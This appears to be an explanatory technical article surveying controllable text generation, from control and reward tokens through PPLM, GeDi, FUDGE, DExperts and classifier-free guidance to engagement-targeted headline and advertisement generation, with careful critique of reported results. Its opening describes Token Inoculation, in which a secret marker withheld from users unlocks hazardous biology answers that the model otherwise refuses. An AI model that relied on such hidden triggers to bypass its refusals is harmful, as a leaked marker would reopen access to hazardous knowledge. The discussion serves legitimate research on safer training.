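*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) introduced Token Inoculation, which uses a marker to make refusals more precise. The marker goes before hazardous sentences in a collection of biology texts, and the model learns to refuse hazardous questions but answer them when the marker is present. The provider never gives users the marker. In an open model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on related and general knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals without the marked answers lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge to 1.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on related and general knowledge to 47.9%, because the model refused harmless questions too.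 When the researchers varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%, the models that retained more correct knowledge when given the marker were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. On multiple-choice questions, marking about 40% of the sentences gave the best balance, and marking many more or many fewer gave worse results.

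### Where the scores come from

All of these scores have something in common. A program or a model reads the text and computes them.

| Work | Target | What computes the score or label |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Toxicity | A classifier, Detoxify |
| Korbak and colleagues | Personal information | Search patterns and a name recogniser |
| Korbak and colleagues | Python style | A style checker |
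| Lu and colleagues | Toxicity | A classifier, Perspective |
| Lu and colleagues | Sentiment | A classifier trained on labelled sentences |
| Lu and colleagues | Repetition | A formula that counts repeated word sequences |
| Sam and colleagues | Harmful content | A language model with a safety rubric |
| Lee and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Similarity of each sentence to two lists of keywords |

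*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest extension of this idea, replaces the choice between *good* and *bad* with 844 features, such as topics and tones, in a model of 3 billion parameters. During training, another language model processes the coming passage, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, detects which of the 844 are present. The new model receives some of these features through a separate input that the text cannot change. It followed steering requests more strongly than comparable open models did with written prompts or activation steering, and it kept following them when hostile prompts called for something else.

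Castillo and colleagues also state exactly when a label can help. Write C for the text so far, Y for the next passage and F for its label, and let H stand for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains when everything after the bar is known. Without the label, the lowest loss that any model can reach is H(Y | C). With the label it is H(Y | C, F). The difference between them,

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F),

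is the information that the label gives about the next passage beyond what the earlier text already gives. If the earlier text makes the label obvious, the difference is close to zero. For this reason the researchers splice together passages from different documents, which makes the earlier text a poorer guide.

The same quantity can be written as H(F | C) − H(F | Y, C). The second term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the passage. When a program computes the label from the passage, that term is zero, so the label's information about the coming passage equals the uncertainty about the label that the earlier text leaves. If a coin toss decides the label, the two terms are equal and the label gives no information about the passage. A score that depends on readers falls between these cases.

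No person scored the text that Korbak and colleagues' models trained on, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. For toxicity, the only human judgements were the labels on an existing set of comments, which Detoxify's developers used to train the classifier. Detoxify always gives the same sentence the same score. Lu and colleagues list rewards related to human preferences as a subject for future work. These results therefore show that a language model can learn to write text that a program will score highly, but not that it could do the same with scores from readers, because two identical posts can receive very different numbers of upvotes, and one would then be labelled *good* and the other *bad*.

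Quark would also be hard to use with click rates, because it needs a score for every new continuation before the next round of training. For toxicity, it sampled 16 continuations for each of 85,000 prompts, or about 1.4 million texts. A classifier can score that many automatically, but a website would have to publish every one and wait for people to read it.

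## Attribute discriminators: steering during generation

Control tokens and reward tokens require training the language model on labelled text. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups developed an alternative that needs less training. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses an attribute discriminator, usually a much smaller model, to correct its choice of words during generation. One language model can then serve any number of attributes, and a new attribute requires only a new discriminator.

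### Bayes' rule for the next token

The rearranged Bayes' rule reweights whole texts, but a program that writes one token at a time needs a version for the next token. Let s be the text so far (the prefix), w a candidate for the next token and a the attribute. Then

p(w | s, a) = p(w | s) · [p(a | s, w) / p(a | s)].

The language model supplies p(w | s), and the discriminator supplies p(a | s, w), the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if w comes next. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it. The program multiplies each candidate's probability under the language model by the discriminator's score, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

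Suppose a model is writing a headline about a new film and has three candidates for the next word. For each one, one discriminator estimates the chance that the finished headline will be positive, and another estimates the chance that it will get more clicks than the site's typical headline.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Sentiment score | Steered by sentiment | Click score | Steered by clicks |
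|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| long | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For sentiment, the products are 0.18, 0.03 and 0.25, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each product by this sum nearly doubles the probability of *great* and cuts that of *awful* to less than a quarter of its old value. *Long* gains a little because its score of 0.50 is above the average of 0.46. The click discriminator changes no probability by more than 0.01. Its scores could still be exactly right if the choice among these three words hardly affects how many people click.

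One remedy is to raise the scores to a power, which acts as a guidance weight and exaggerates the differences between them. With a power of 20, the click discriminator moves the probabilities to 0.38, 0.18 and 0.44, so *great* gains about as much as it did from the sentiment discriminator. But the power also magnifies errors. Suppose the true chances for *great* and *awful* are 0.50 and 0.51, so each score is off by 0.02. With the same power, correct scores would have lowered *great* to 0.17 and raised *awful* to 0.39, so these small errors reverse the steering.

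Small adjustments at every token don't add up to strong control either. When the bracketed ratios are multiplied over a whole text, each denominator cancels the numerator from the step before, leaving p(a | x) / p(a), where x is the finished text. If headlines have a 0.50 chance of doing well on average and the best one has a 0.55 chance, exact conditioning makes the best one only 1.1 times as likely as before, however many tokens it contains.

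### Where the attribute score comes from

Scoring every candidate token with an ordinary classifier is slow. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the classifier would have to process the text so far tens of thousands of times, each time with a different token at the end, to choose each next token. The methods of this period differ mainly in how they avoid that work.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did not score the candidates at all. Their method, PPLM, works on the vectors that a language model stores for each earlier token and uses to predict the next one. For each new token it goes through these steps:

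1. The language model processes the text so far, and a small attribute model uses the resulting internal vectors to estimate the chance of the attribute.
2. The program computes the gradient of this estimate, which is the direction in which to change the stored vectors to raise it fastest.
3. It moves the vectors a small step in that direction, and repeats the process 3 to 10 times.
4. The language model predicts the next token again from the changed vectors, and the program samples from this prediction.

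PPLM leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters. Following its gradient alone soon produces unnatural text that scores highly without having the attribute, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the original predictions and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones.

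Dathathri and colleagues tested gradients against a simpler use of the same attribute model, which is to write several texts normally and keep the one with the best score. Human raters judged the output of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters:

| Version | On the requested topic | With the requested sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
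| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Choosing among samples helped much more with sentiment than with topic. A model writes negative sentences fairly often without any steering, so a few samples will probably include one, but it rarely writes about outer space by chance. In separate side-by-side comparisons, the full method was on topic more often than CTRL (56% against 50%) but matched the target sentiment less often (70% against 77%).

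Computing the gradients is slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds for the same model without steering. At those speeds, a 256-token passage would take about 13 minutes with PPLM and 15 seconds without it.

Their own method needs 0.095 seconds per token because it uses a language model as the discriminator. The team worked at Salesforce, where CTRL came from, and trained a small model with control tokens for an attribute and its opposite. A language model gives the probability of every possible next token in a single pass. One pass with the label *positive* and one with *negative* therefore provide everything that Bayes' rule needs to score the whole vocabulary:

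p(a | s, w) = p(a) · p(s, w | a) / [p(a) · p(s, w | a) + p(b) · p(s, w | b)],

where b is the opposite label. For example, suppose that the labels are equally common and the text so far fits both equally well. If *great* has a probability of 0.09 after the positive label and 0.01 after the negative one, its score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. GeDi then raises the scores to a power above 1 and drops some of the lowest-scoring tokens altogether.

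Comparing two labels also removes whatever they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews gives *cinematic* a high probability after either label, so the word gets a neutral score. Krause and colleagues tested this by asking for positive and negative continuations of book openings. Raters thought that 61% of the positive continuations resembled film reviews when the small model wrote them itself, but only 2% did when it guided GPT-2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave GPT-2's text 3.18 for positivity without steering, 3.65 with positive guidance and 1.98 with negative guidance. PPLM scored 3.53 for positive and 2.62 for negative. CTRL, which had learned its ratings from Amazon reviews, scored 2.86 and 2.90, so its labels did not usefully change the positivity of the continuations. The test used only 50 openings with two ratings per text, but the gap between GeDi's positive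 and negative guidance is large.

After training on four news topics, GeDi could also steer toward others, such as *space*, *history* and *climate*, when given only the topic word. This worked well after short, neutral openings and less well after longer ones.

#### Training on unfinished text

The score in the formula applies to the finished text, but the discriminator has to compute it from an unfinished one. PPLM's classifier takes only the next token into account. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict the complete text's label from a prefix. They cut each training text after every token and gave each prefix the label of the full text. A formal sentence of twelve tokens becomes twelve examples labelled *formal*, the first of which may be just the word *I*. During generation, the classifier scores only the 200 candidates with the highest probability under the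 language model.

One test of FUDGE was to complete rhyming couplets. Given the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the program had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Three discriminators handled metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and the program added the logarithms of their scores. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and none for PPLM or the unsteered model. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45% because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. One successful line ends "That's pretty clear", to rhyme with *fear*. The program could have written *clear* two syllables earlier, but *pretty* moved it to the end of the line.

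Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM needed a few hours. In translation from informal Spanish, FUDGE raised the average formality score of the English from 0.41 to 0.48 without making the translations less accurate. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised the formality score to 0.97 but cut the accuracy score from 22.0 to 9.6. Yang and Klein point out that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier makes errors and the right token may not be among the 200 candidates.

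#### Replacing the classifier with two writers

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dispensed with probabilities of the attribute. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on harmless online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and at each step used

steered logit = ordinary logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit).

DExperts multiplies each candidate's probability by the ratio p(w | s, expert) / p(w | s, anti-expert), raised to the power α, and then normalizes the probabilities. If the two models represent harmless and harmful text well, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is the factor by which the candidate changes the odds that the text is harmless. The ratio has no upper limit, so DExperts can keep steering even after the text clearly has the attribute. Steering with a score such as FUDGE's weakens at that point because the score levels off near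 1.

With α at 2, DExperts reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 12.8%. GeDi reached 21.7% in the same test, and PPLM reached 51.8% on a smaller set of prompts. Toxicity was scored with Perspective. Text from DExperts was also more fluent than GeDi's, with a perplexity of 32 compared with 60 (unsteered GPT-2 had 25). Human raters compared single continuations instead of the worst of 25, and judged the text from DExperts less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. Quark later did better than DExperts, but it requires retraining the language model.

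Generating each token requires running three models, though two of them can be small. Experts with the smallest GPT-2 did slightly better on toxicity (11.8%) than the large ones, but their output was somewhat less fluent. The method also roughly matched GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor. Because it uses only output probabilities, Liu and colleagues could apply it to a version of GPT-3 without access to its weights. OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but this was enough to lower the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

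### Guidance without a discriminator

Classifier-free guidance uses the writing model itself to judge which tokens fit the condition. *Generative Models* (2026) recounts that Ho and Salimans introduced it for image generation in 2022, soon after others had begun to steer image models with separate classifiers. It produced better images. A model of p(x | c) has to account for the whole image, whereas a classifier can ignore most of it and still get the label right, so an image can be classified correctly and still look wrong. PPLM produces unnatural text without its safeguards for a similar reason.

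Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the idea to language models. The derivation starts from steering with a classifier and a guidance weight γ, which gives each text a probability proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so the classifier can be replaced with two predictions from the same language model. For a single token this gives

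log p(w | s) + γ × [log p(w | s, c) − log p(w | s)].

Fan and colleagues used this formula to amplify their topic labels. Here the condition c is usually the prompt or an instruction, and the program obtains p(w | s) by running the model again without c. In the three-word example, suppose that an instruction to be positive changes the probabilities from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.39, 0.07 and 0.54. A guidance weight of 2 then gives 0.56, 0.01 and 0.43, the same result as squaring the sentiment discriminator's scores.

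The second pass can also use a different instruction, called a negative prompt, instead of no instruction. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on GPT4All, an early open chatbot. They used its default instruction as the negative prompt and steered toward an edited version that asked, for instance, for a sad response. In 75% of comparisons at a weight of 3, human judges said the guided answer followed the edited instruction better than the ordinary answer did. Guided answers remained as relevant to the user's question at that weight, but became less relevant at weights of 4 and above.

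On other tasks, guidance starts to hurt at lower weights. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a weight of 1.1 and 8.6% at a weight of 2. With 100 attempts per problem, even a weight of 1.1 lowered the success rate, from 22.0% to 20.1%, because guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens and some problems had been solved only by an unusual attempt. Guidance takes two passes per token, so the fair comparison is with an unguided model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on five of nine benchmarks, and each did better on two of the other four.

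Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) later tested guidance with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user's message. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with and without the system prompt and amplified the difference in its predictions. To avoid bizarre words, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. They repeated the test on a version of the model they had trained further to follow system prompts. The table gives the score without guidance and the best score among ten guidance weights from 1.1 to 2.0.

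| Test | Original model | With guidance | Further trained model | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the system prompt | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Conversations filled with examples of an unrelated task | 63.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Precise instructions, such as word limits | 66.6 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Attempts to get around a password | 55.4 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
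| Games and security tasks with rules | 62.3 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |

Picking the best weight separately for each test slightly overstates the benefit of guidance. Only the original model's gains on unrelated tasks and precise instructions are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Further training alone did better than guidance alone on every test, and adding guidance after that training gained at most 2.6 points. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for following the system prompt. The formula is consistent with this, since it can only enlarge a difference between two existing predictions.

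The method is not widely used for language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). One reason may be that a single weight doesn't suit all prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examined this in a masked diffusion language model, which fills in blanks over many passes instead of writing from left to right. In each of 13 groups of 200 prompts, some succeeded without guidance, some succeeded only with it, some failed because of it and some failed either way, differences that an average success rate doesn't show.

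Guidance without a classifier still has trouble optimizing for clicks. If c is an instruction, guidance can use only what the model has already learned about popular headlines, as with a steering token. If c is a reward token learned from click data, guidance can use readers' actual behavior, but a weak link between words and clicks makes the predictions with and without c nearly equal, so a large weight mostly amplifies error.

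### Predicting an outcome from the first words

A discriminator for clicks also has to make its prediction before the headline exists. Its best possible estimate for a prefix is an average over everything that could follow:

p(a | s) = the sum over all finished texts x that begin with s of p(x | s) · p(a | x).

Suppose a headline begins with "What is behind", and half of the likely continuations have a 0.60 chance of doing well while the other half have a 0.40 chance. The correct score for the prefix is the average, 0.50, which doesn't help decide whether to continue this way. Because of this averaging, scores always vary less across prefixes than across finished texts. When the signal is weak, the differences between prefixes are too small to guide generation much.

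The loss is smaller for attributes that a few words can determine. Once a review has begun "The chicken was delicious", most continuations will be positive. A rhyme depends on the last word of the line, but FUDGE's rhyme discriminator also receives the required sound and the number of syllables left, so it can predict which words make the rhyme easier to reach. No comparable input exists for a click discriminator, because readers respond to the whole headline, along with the picture and everything else on the page.

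The discriminator's scores are least reliable at the start of a headline, which makes this problem worse because the first words largely fix the subject and angle. By the time the scores become more reliable, only a few ways of finishing the sentence remain.

Cutting a twelve-token headline into prefixes gives FUDGE twelve training examples but only one outcome, and if that outcome was a matter of luck, all twelve labels are wrong. For the couplets, Yang and Klein could make up for weak evidence with quantity. They sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2, and a program could check the metre and rhymes of as many as they liked. These samples also matched the formula, which averages over the texts that the language model would write, because they came from the same model. Click records come from headlines by journalists, who may continue "What is behind" quite differently from the model.

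A program can avoid scoring prefixes by writing several complete headlines and choosing the one with the highest score, as in the simpler version of PPLM's test. The discriminator then scores the whole headline, but it must still distinguish successful headlines from unsuccessful ones.

### A headline rewriter built on FUDGE

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa et al., 2026) uses FUDGE to make news headlines more engaging. It treats clickbait as an excess of ordinary journalistic devices, such as posing a question or holding back a detail, and aims to strengthen these devices without overdoing them. It lists ten devices, each with an acceptable and an excessive form. For example, a headline can omit a detail but keep the main fact, or hide the main fact to make readers click.

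Two discriminators guide the language model. One estimates which of the devices a headline uses, and the other estimates whether it is clickbait. For each candidate token the program computes

log p(w | s) + λ₁ × (score for the requested devices) − λ₂ × (clickbait score),

where the two weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between engagement and restraint. As in FUDGE, both discriminators train on every prefix of each headline, with the complete headline's labels. Aperstein and colleagues consider very short prefixes unreliable and give them less weight in training.

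The researchers labeled headlines by how they were produced, without using readers' judgments. They took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, rewrite each one as clickbait using up to three named tactics. They labeled the original *neutral* and the rewrite *clickbait*, along with the names of its tactics. The discriminators therefore learned what GPT-4o-mini writes when asked for a curiosity gap or an exaggeration. The tactic labels are also imprecise. When asked for an emotional trigger in a headline about Swiss broadcasting fees, GPT-4o-mini wrote "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate", which is closer to a curiosity gap.

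The clickbait discriminator scored above 0.99 at separating the two classes on new headlines from the same process, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Aperstein and colleagues expected this because of how they had made the data. A classifier could probably do well by telling Reuters's style from GPT-4o-mini's, so the result doesn't show how it would judge headlines from other writers.

The two discriminators also conflict because of their training data. Every rewrite used its tactics to excess, so the discriminator meant to encourage acceptable devices learned them from clickbait, and the other discriminator penalises the same wording. The published examples suggest that the two are hard to balance. With the clickbait penalty off, a plain report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract became "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?"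 With the penalty on, it became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and adds an insinuation.

The only evidence for the finished system is five such headlines, each with two rewrites. Aperstein and colleagues write of measurable gains in "engagement salience" but report no measurements of it for the rewrites, and they never measured clicks. They leave human judgements and real-world engagement metrics to future work. The system steers toward attributes that its designers expect to attract readers, but at least one of those expectations is uncertain. The paper cites Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), who found that headlines can reveal too little as well as too much, so making them vaguer does not always increase engagement.

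## Experiments with engagement as a control label

Goyal and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, took a more direct approach than the headline rewriter's in *CaM-Gen* (2020, revised 2022). They labeled each text with the response that readers gave it. The paper is an early direct test of control tokens for an external metric. They expected a plain token to be too weak, because articles that draw the same response can differ widely in wording.

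### Four ways to give a model an engagement target

The team used two collections of news articles. The first, from the data company Webhose, contains 39,192 articles that mention the coronavirus, with figures for total participation and replies. The second contains 9,403 New York Times articles with counts of comments and upvotes. For each metric, the team sorted the articles into low, medium and high classes. The Webhose cut-offs for participation were 2 and 21, so articles in the low class, about half of the collection, had drawn almost no discussion. The New York Times classes were nearly equal in size.

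Goyal and colleagues took a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, already trained on general web text, and trained it further on the articles. They put a metric token, such as one for high participation, before each article, followed by the article's topic and keywords. For Webhose, programs supplied one of 20 topics and the ten most distinctive words. The user requests a new article by giving the model a metric token, a topic and keywords.

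The baseline uses only this token, as CTRL does. The other three versions each add something to the one before.

One addition feeds the metric into every layer of the network. Each layer of GPT-2 updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from earlier positions, a step called attention. A vector called the query determines how much weight each earlier position gets. Goyal and colleagues compute the query from the metric, so the target can change which earlier words matter most. The layers also contain a normalisation step, which gives the numbers in a vector v a standard average and spread and then adjusts them:

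γ × (v − mean) / standard deviation + β

The scale γ and shift β are normally the same for every text, but here they depend on the metric, because ordinary normalisation could remove the information about the target.

The next version adds a metric loss during training. This loss is high when fastText, a simple classifier, gives the model's own output a low probability of belonging to the target class. The classifier learned from the engagement that past articles received, and it relies mainly on which words and short phrases a text contains.

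The full version adds a causal loss. Another program measures features of the output, such as the number of words or verbs, and uses them to predict the engagement class. Training also pushes the output toward the features of the original article and toward features that indicate the target class. The team included only features that appeared to cause engagement.

### Estimating the effect of a feature

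Long articles may get fewer replies than short ones without length being the reason, since they may cover different subjects. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a method that compares articles while adjusting for their other features. For length, it works like this:

1. A small neural network estimates the probability p that an article is long, given its other features. This probability is called the propensity score.
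2. Another network learns from the long articles to predict engagement from those other features. A third does the same for the short articles.
3. The program estimates how each article would do if it were long. For a short article, it uses the prediction of the network trained on long ones. For a long article, it uses prediction + (actual result − prediction) / p.
4. It estimates in the same way how each article would do if it were short.
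5. The average difference between the two estimates is the average treatment effect of length.

Suppose a long article scores 0.6 for engagement, the network predicted 0.5, and p is 0.25. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.1/0.25, or 0.9. The prediction error of 0.1 counts four times because only a quarter of articles like this one are long, so each long one also represents three short ones.

For participation, the largest estimated effects were +1.23 for the number of sentences and −1.48 for the number of nouns. The number of words had an effect of −0.38. The team kept every feature with an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction.

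These estimates may be unreliable. The propensity networks classified 93% to 96% of articles correctly, which Goyal and colleagues treat as a strength. But if an article's other features almost determine whether it is long, there are few similar short articles to compare it with. Some values of p will then be tiny, and a long article with p = 0.02 would be counted fifty times. The effects also differ between two closely related metrics on the same articles. More adjectives appear to lower participation (−0.24) but raise replies (+0.95), and verbs show the opposite pattern. The adjustment also doesn't account for causes outside the article, such as the size of a site's readership.

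The effects on the New York Times articles were much smaller, and the team lowered the cut-off to 0.01. At 0.1, only the effect of word count on comments would have qualified.

### What the accuracies mean

Goyal and colleagues measured control by classifying the generated articles with fastText and counting how often the predicted class matched the requested one. The table also shows the base rate of the largest class, meaning its share of the articles, which equals the accuracy of always guessing that class.

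| Metric | Largest class in the data | Token only | Metric in attention and normalisation | With metric loss | With causal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 52.3% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% | 69.9% |
| Replies | 52.2% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 68.3% |
| Comments | 33.7% | 37.2% | 49.9% | 53.8% | 54.4% |
| Upvotes | 33.6% | 39.5% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 59.5% |

On the Webhose articles, the token-only version scored 51.9%, almost exactly the base rate of 52%. Whether this means the token did nothing depends on which targets the team requested in the test. A model that ignored the token and always wrote articles that fastText classifies as low would score 52% if the requested classes were as common as they are in the data. If the team requested each class equally often, that model would score 33%, and 51.9% would indicate some real control.

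Goyal and colleagues do not state how they chose the targets, but they mention comparing each output with real test articles that had the same keywords and target. This suggests that the targets came from those articles and followed their distribution. The scores fit this reading, since they are near 52% on Webhose, where one class makes up 52% of the data, and in the high thirties on the New York Times articles, where the classes are equal in size. But the Webhose model had four times as much training data, which could explain part of the difference. So the token probably had little or no effect on Webhose and at most a small one on the New York Times articles, where scores were four to six points above the base rate.

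Even that small margin may not come from the token. If the target and the keywords come from the same real article, the keywords partly predict the target. For example, articles about school closures may draw more comments than articles about shipping rates. If so, a model that ignored the token and wrote about school closures would still often match the target.

The keywords may also explain why the engagement token was not more useful. On real articles, fastText predicted the correct class about 80% of the time, from 79.8% for participation to 81.4% for replies. Engagement was therefore clearly related to vocabulary, contrary to what Goyal and colleagues expected, and a token for it should have helped. But as the formula from Castillo and colleagues shows, a label helps a model only to the extent that it adds information to the preceding text. If fastText was mostly recognising subjects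 that draw comments, the topic and keywords already gave the generator most of the information in the token.

The baseline may also have been poorly built. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between an output and a reference article, was 0.010 for the token-only version on participation and 0.201 for the full version. Any two English articles share words such as *the* and *of*, so a value of 0.010 suggests very short or broken output. The problem did not occur with the New York Times articles, where the token-only version had the highest ROUGE-1 of the four versions.

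For these reasons, the New York Times results offer the clearest evidence that engagement labels can work. Feeding the metric into attention and normalisation raised accuracy from 37.2% to 49.9% for comments and from 39.5% to 46.0% for upvotes. Neither version compared here used fastText in training, so the model could not learn that classifier's weaknesses. If the team generated one article for each of the roughly 940 in the test set, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, and gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

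The gains from the metric loss are harder to interpret, because the training loss and the test both relied on fastText classifiers trained on engagement records. An imperfect judge isn't necessarily a generous one. Suppose that it is right 80% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong classes. A generator that hits the target with probability t would then score

0.8 × t + 0.1 × (1 − t).

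A perfect generator would score only 80%, and the 59.5% for upvotes would correspond to a true success rate of 71%. Both figures assume that the judge makes the same errors on generated text as on real articles. A model trained against such a classifier can learn which words produce a "high" label, whether or not those words attract readers.

For participation, perplexity fell from 15.1 to 3.0 when Goyal and colleagues added the metric loss. They take the drop as a sign of less noisy writing. A perplexity of 3 means that each token was about as predictable to GPT-2 as a choice among three equally likely ones. Very repetitive text can also score this low, so the figure doesn't establish that the articles were fluent.

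The causal loss added seven to eight points on Webhose, about six for upvotes and almost nothing for comments. The gain for upvotes is surprising, because no text feature had an estimated effect on upvotes larger than 0.05. Perhaps the extra feedback during training helped more than the choice of features did. The comparison did not include a version with features chosen by ordinary correlation, which would have tested this.

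Goyal and colleagues recognised that fastText was a weak evaluator and looked for other evidence. The full version generated shorter articles when the target was high participation than when it was low, consistent with the negative estimated effect of word count. In the token-only version, such features varied little or inconsistently with the target. This shows that the causal loss worked as designed. But word count is an attribute, and earlier methods could already control attributes. The claim that shorter articles attract more participation rests on the causal estimates, and no readers saw the generated articles.

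### Larger models and the outcome in the prompt

GPT-2 is small, so a larger model with more data might learn a relation that it missed. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Large Content and Behavior Models* (2023), using a model with 13 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Their data included more than 40,000 YouTube videos and 168 million posts from 10,135 company accounts on Twitter. They argue that language models learn little about the effects of messages because developers usually remove likes, shares and clicks from the training text, and they propose putting these numbers back.

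The prompt includes the engagement target in plain words. For Twitter, the prompt gives the company, the account, the date and a description of any picture, followed by a sentence such as "This tweet has low likes." The model learns to write the actual tweet. For YouTube, the prompt includes the number of views, the share of viewers who liked the video and how often people replayed each scene, and the model learns to fill in missing speech. These numbers are reward tokens written as ordinary text. The model also learns the reverse task of predicting the audience's response from the content.

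On the writing tasks, the new model beat GPT-3.5, a larger general-purpose model from OpenAI that was given only a few examples. When the test tweets came from a later period than the training tweets, the new model scored 70.0 on BLEU-1, a measure of how many of the output's words also occur in the real tweet, and GPT-3.5 scored 57.7. On the YouTube task, which was to choose the missing speech from 25 options, the new model was correct 48.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 19.3% for the unmodified chatbot that the new model was built on.

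Both tests measure how well a model reconstructs what a company said. A tweet that would have earned far more likes than the original would score badly on BLEU if it used different words. The YouTube options came at random from the whole test set, so they often differed in subject. In a printed example from a video-editing tutorial, the wrong answers include a phrase about a Samsung phone and a fragment about regulations. A model can rule these out without using the replay figures. Khandelwal and colleagues concede that strong knowledge of content could help a lot on this task and that behaviour "brings in little variance". They still cite the result as evidence that the model can generate content optimised for behaviour.

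The team could have isolated the label's effect by training the same model on the same tweets without the sentence about likes, or by asking the finished model for a "high" and a "low" version of each tweet and comparing them. They report neither of these simple experiments. The model had learned something about likes, since it could tell whether a later tweet had high or low likes 74.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-3.5. But its prompt named the account and the date, which may predict likes better than the wording does. A model that predicts likes well may also still make little use of the label when it writes.

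Memorable advertising is a more promising counterexample, because the research started from careful measurements of people. In *Long-Term Ad Memorability* (SI, Singh and colleagues, 2023), 1,749 participants watched advertisements from a set of 2,205, covering 276 brands, and reported one to three days later which brands they remembered. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and ranked the advertisements by brand recall in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A label based on these measurements should therefore be less noisy than one based on a single upvote count.

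The researchers first trained a model called Henry to predict recall. Its predictions correlated at 0.55 with people's recall of new advertisements, and at 0.42 for brands absent from its training data. They then collected 5 million advertisements from social media, scored them with Henry and kept those that scored above 65 out of 100. They trained a language model with 13 billion parameters to write scene descriptions and dialogue for these advertisements, given the brand, title and length.

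Every prompt asks for a "memorable" advertisement, so the word can't teach the model to distinguish memorable advertisements from forgettable ones. The model learns that distinction from the selection of training data. This makes the method closer to data filtering, which Korbak and colleagues compared with reward tokens, than to a control token.

| Training data or method | Average change in predicted memorability |
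|---|---|
| 2 million collected advertisements, not selected by score | −7% |
| 800,000 collected advertisements with high scores from Henry | +20% |
| 650 advertisements that participants remembered well | +31% |
| 820,000 advertisements, combining high-scoring and well-remembered ones | +44% |
| GPT-4 with five well-remembered examples in the prompt | +18% |

The changes compare each generated advertisement with the original that had the same brand and title. Selection clearly matters, and training on the 650 advertisements chosen by people's actual recall produced larger gains than training on 800,000 chosen by Henry. SI and colleagues scored the results with a version of Henry trained on all the recall data. This was the best predictor available, but a generator that learned from Henry's choices will tend to produce advertisements that Henry scores highly.

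The average gain also depends on how memorable the original advertisements were. The best version improved on forgettable originals by 89% and on memorable ones by only 12%. A generator whose advertisements all scored 75 would show an 88% improvement over an original that scored 40, but none over one that scored 75. The 12% gain is therefore the harder one to achieve. GPT-4's advertisements scored 13% lower than the memorable originals.

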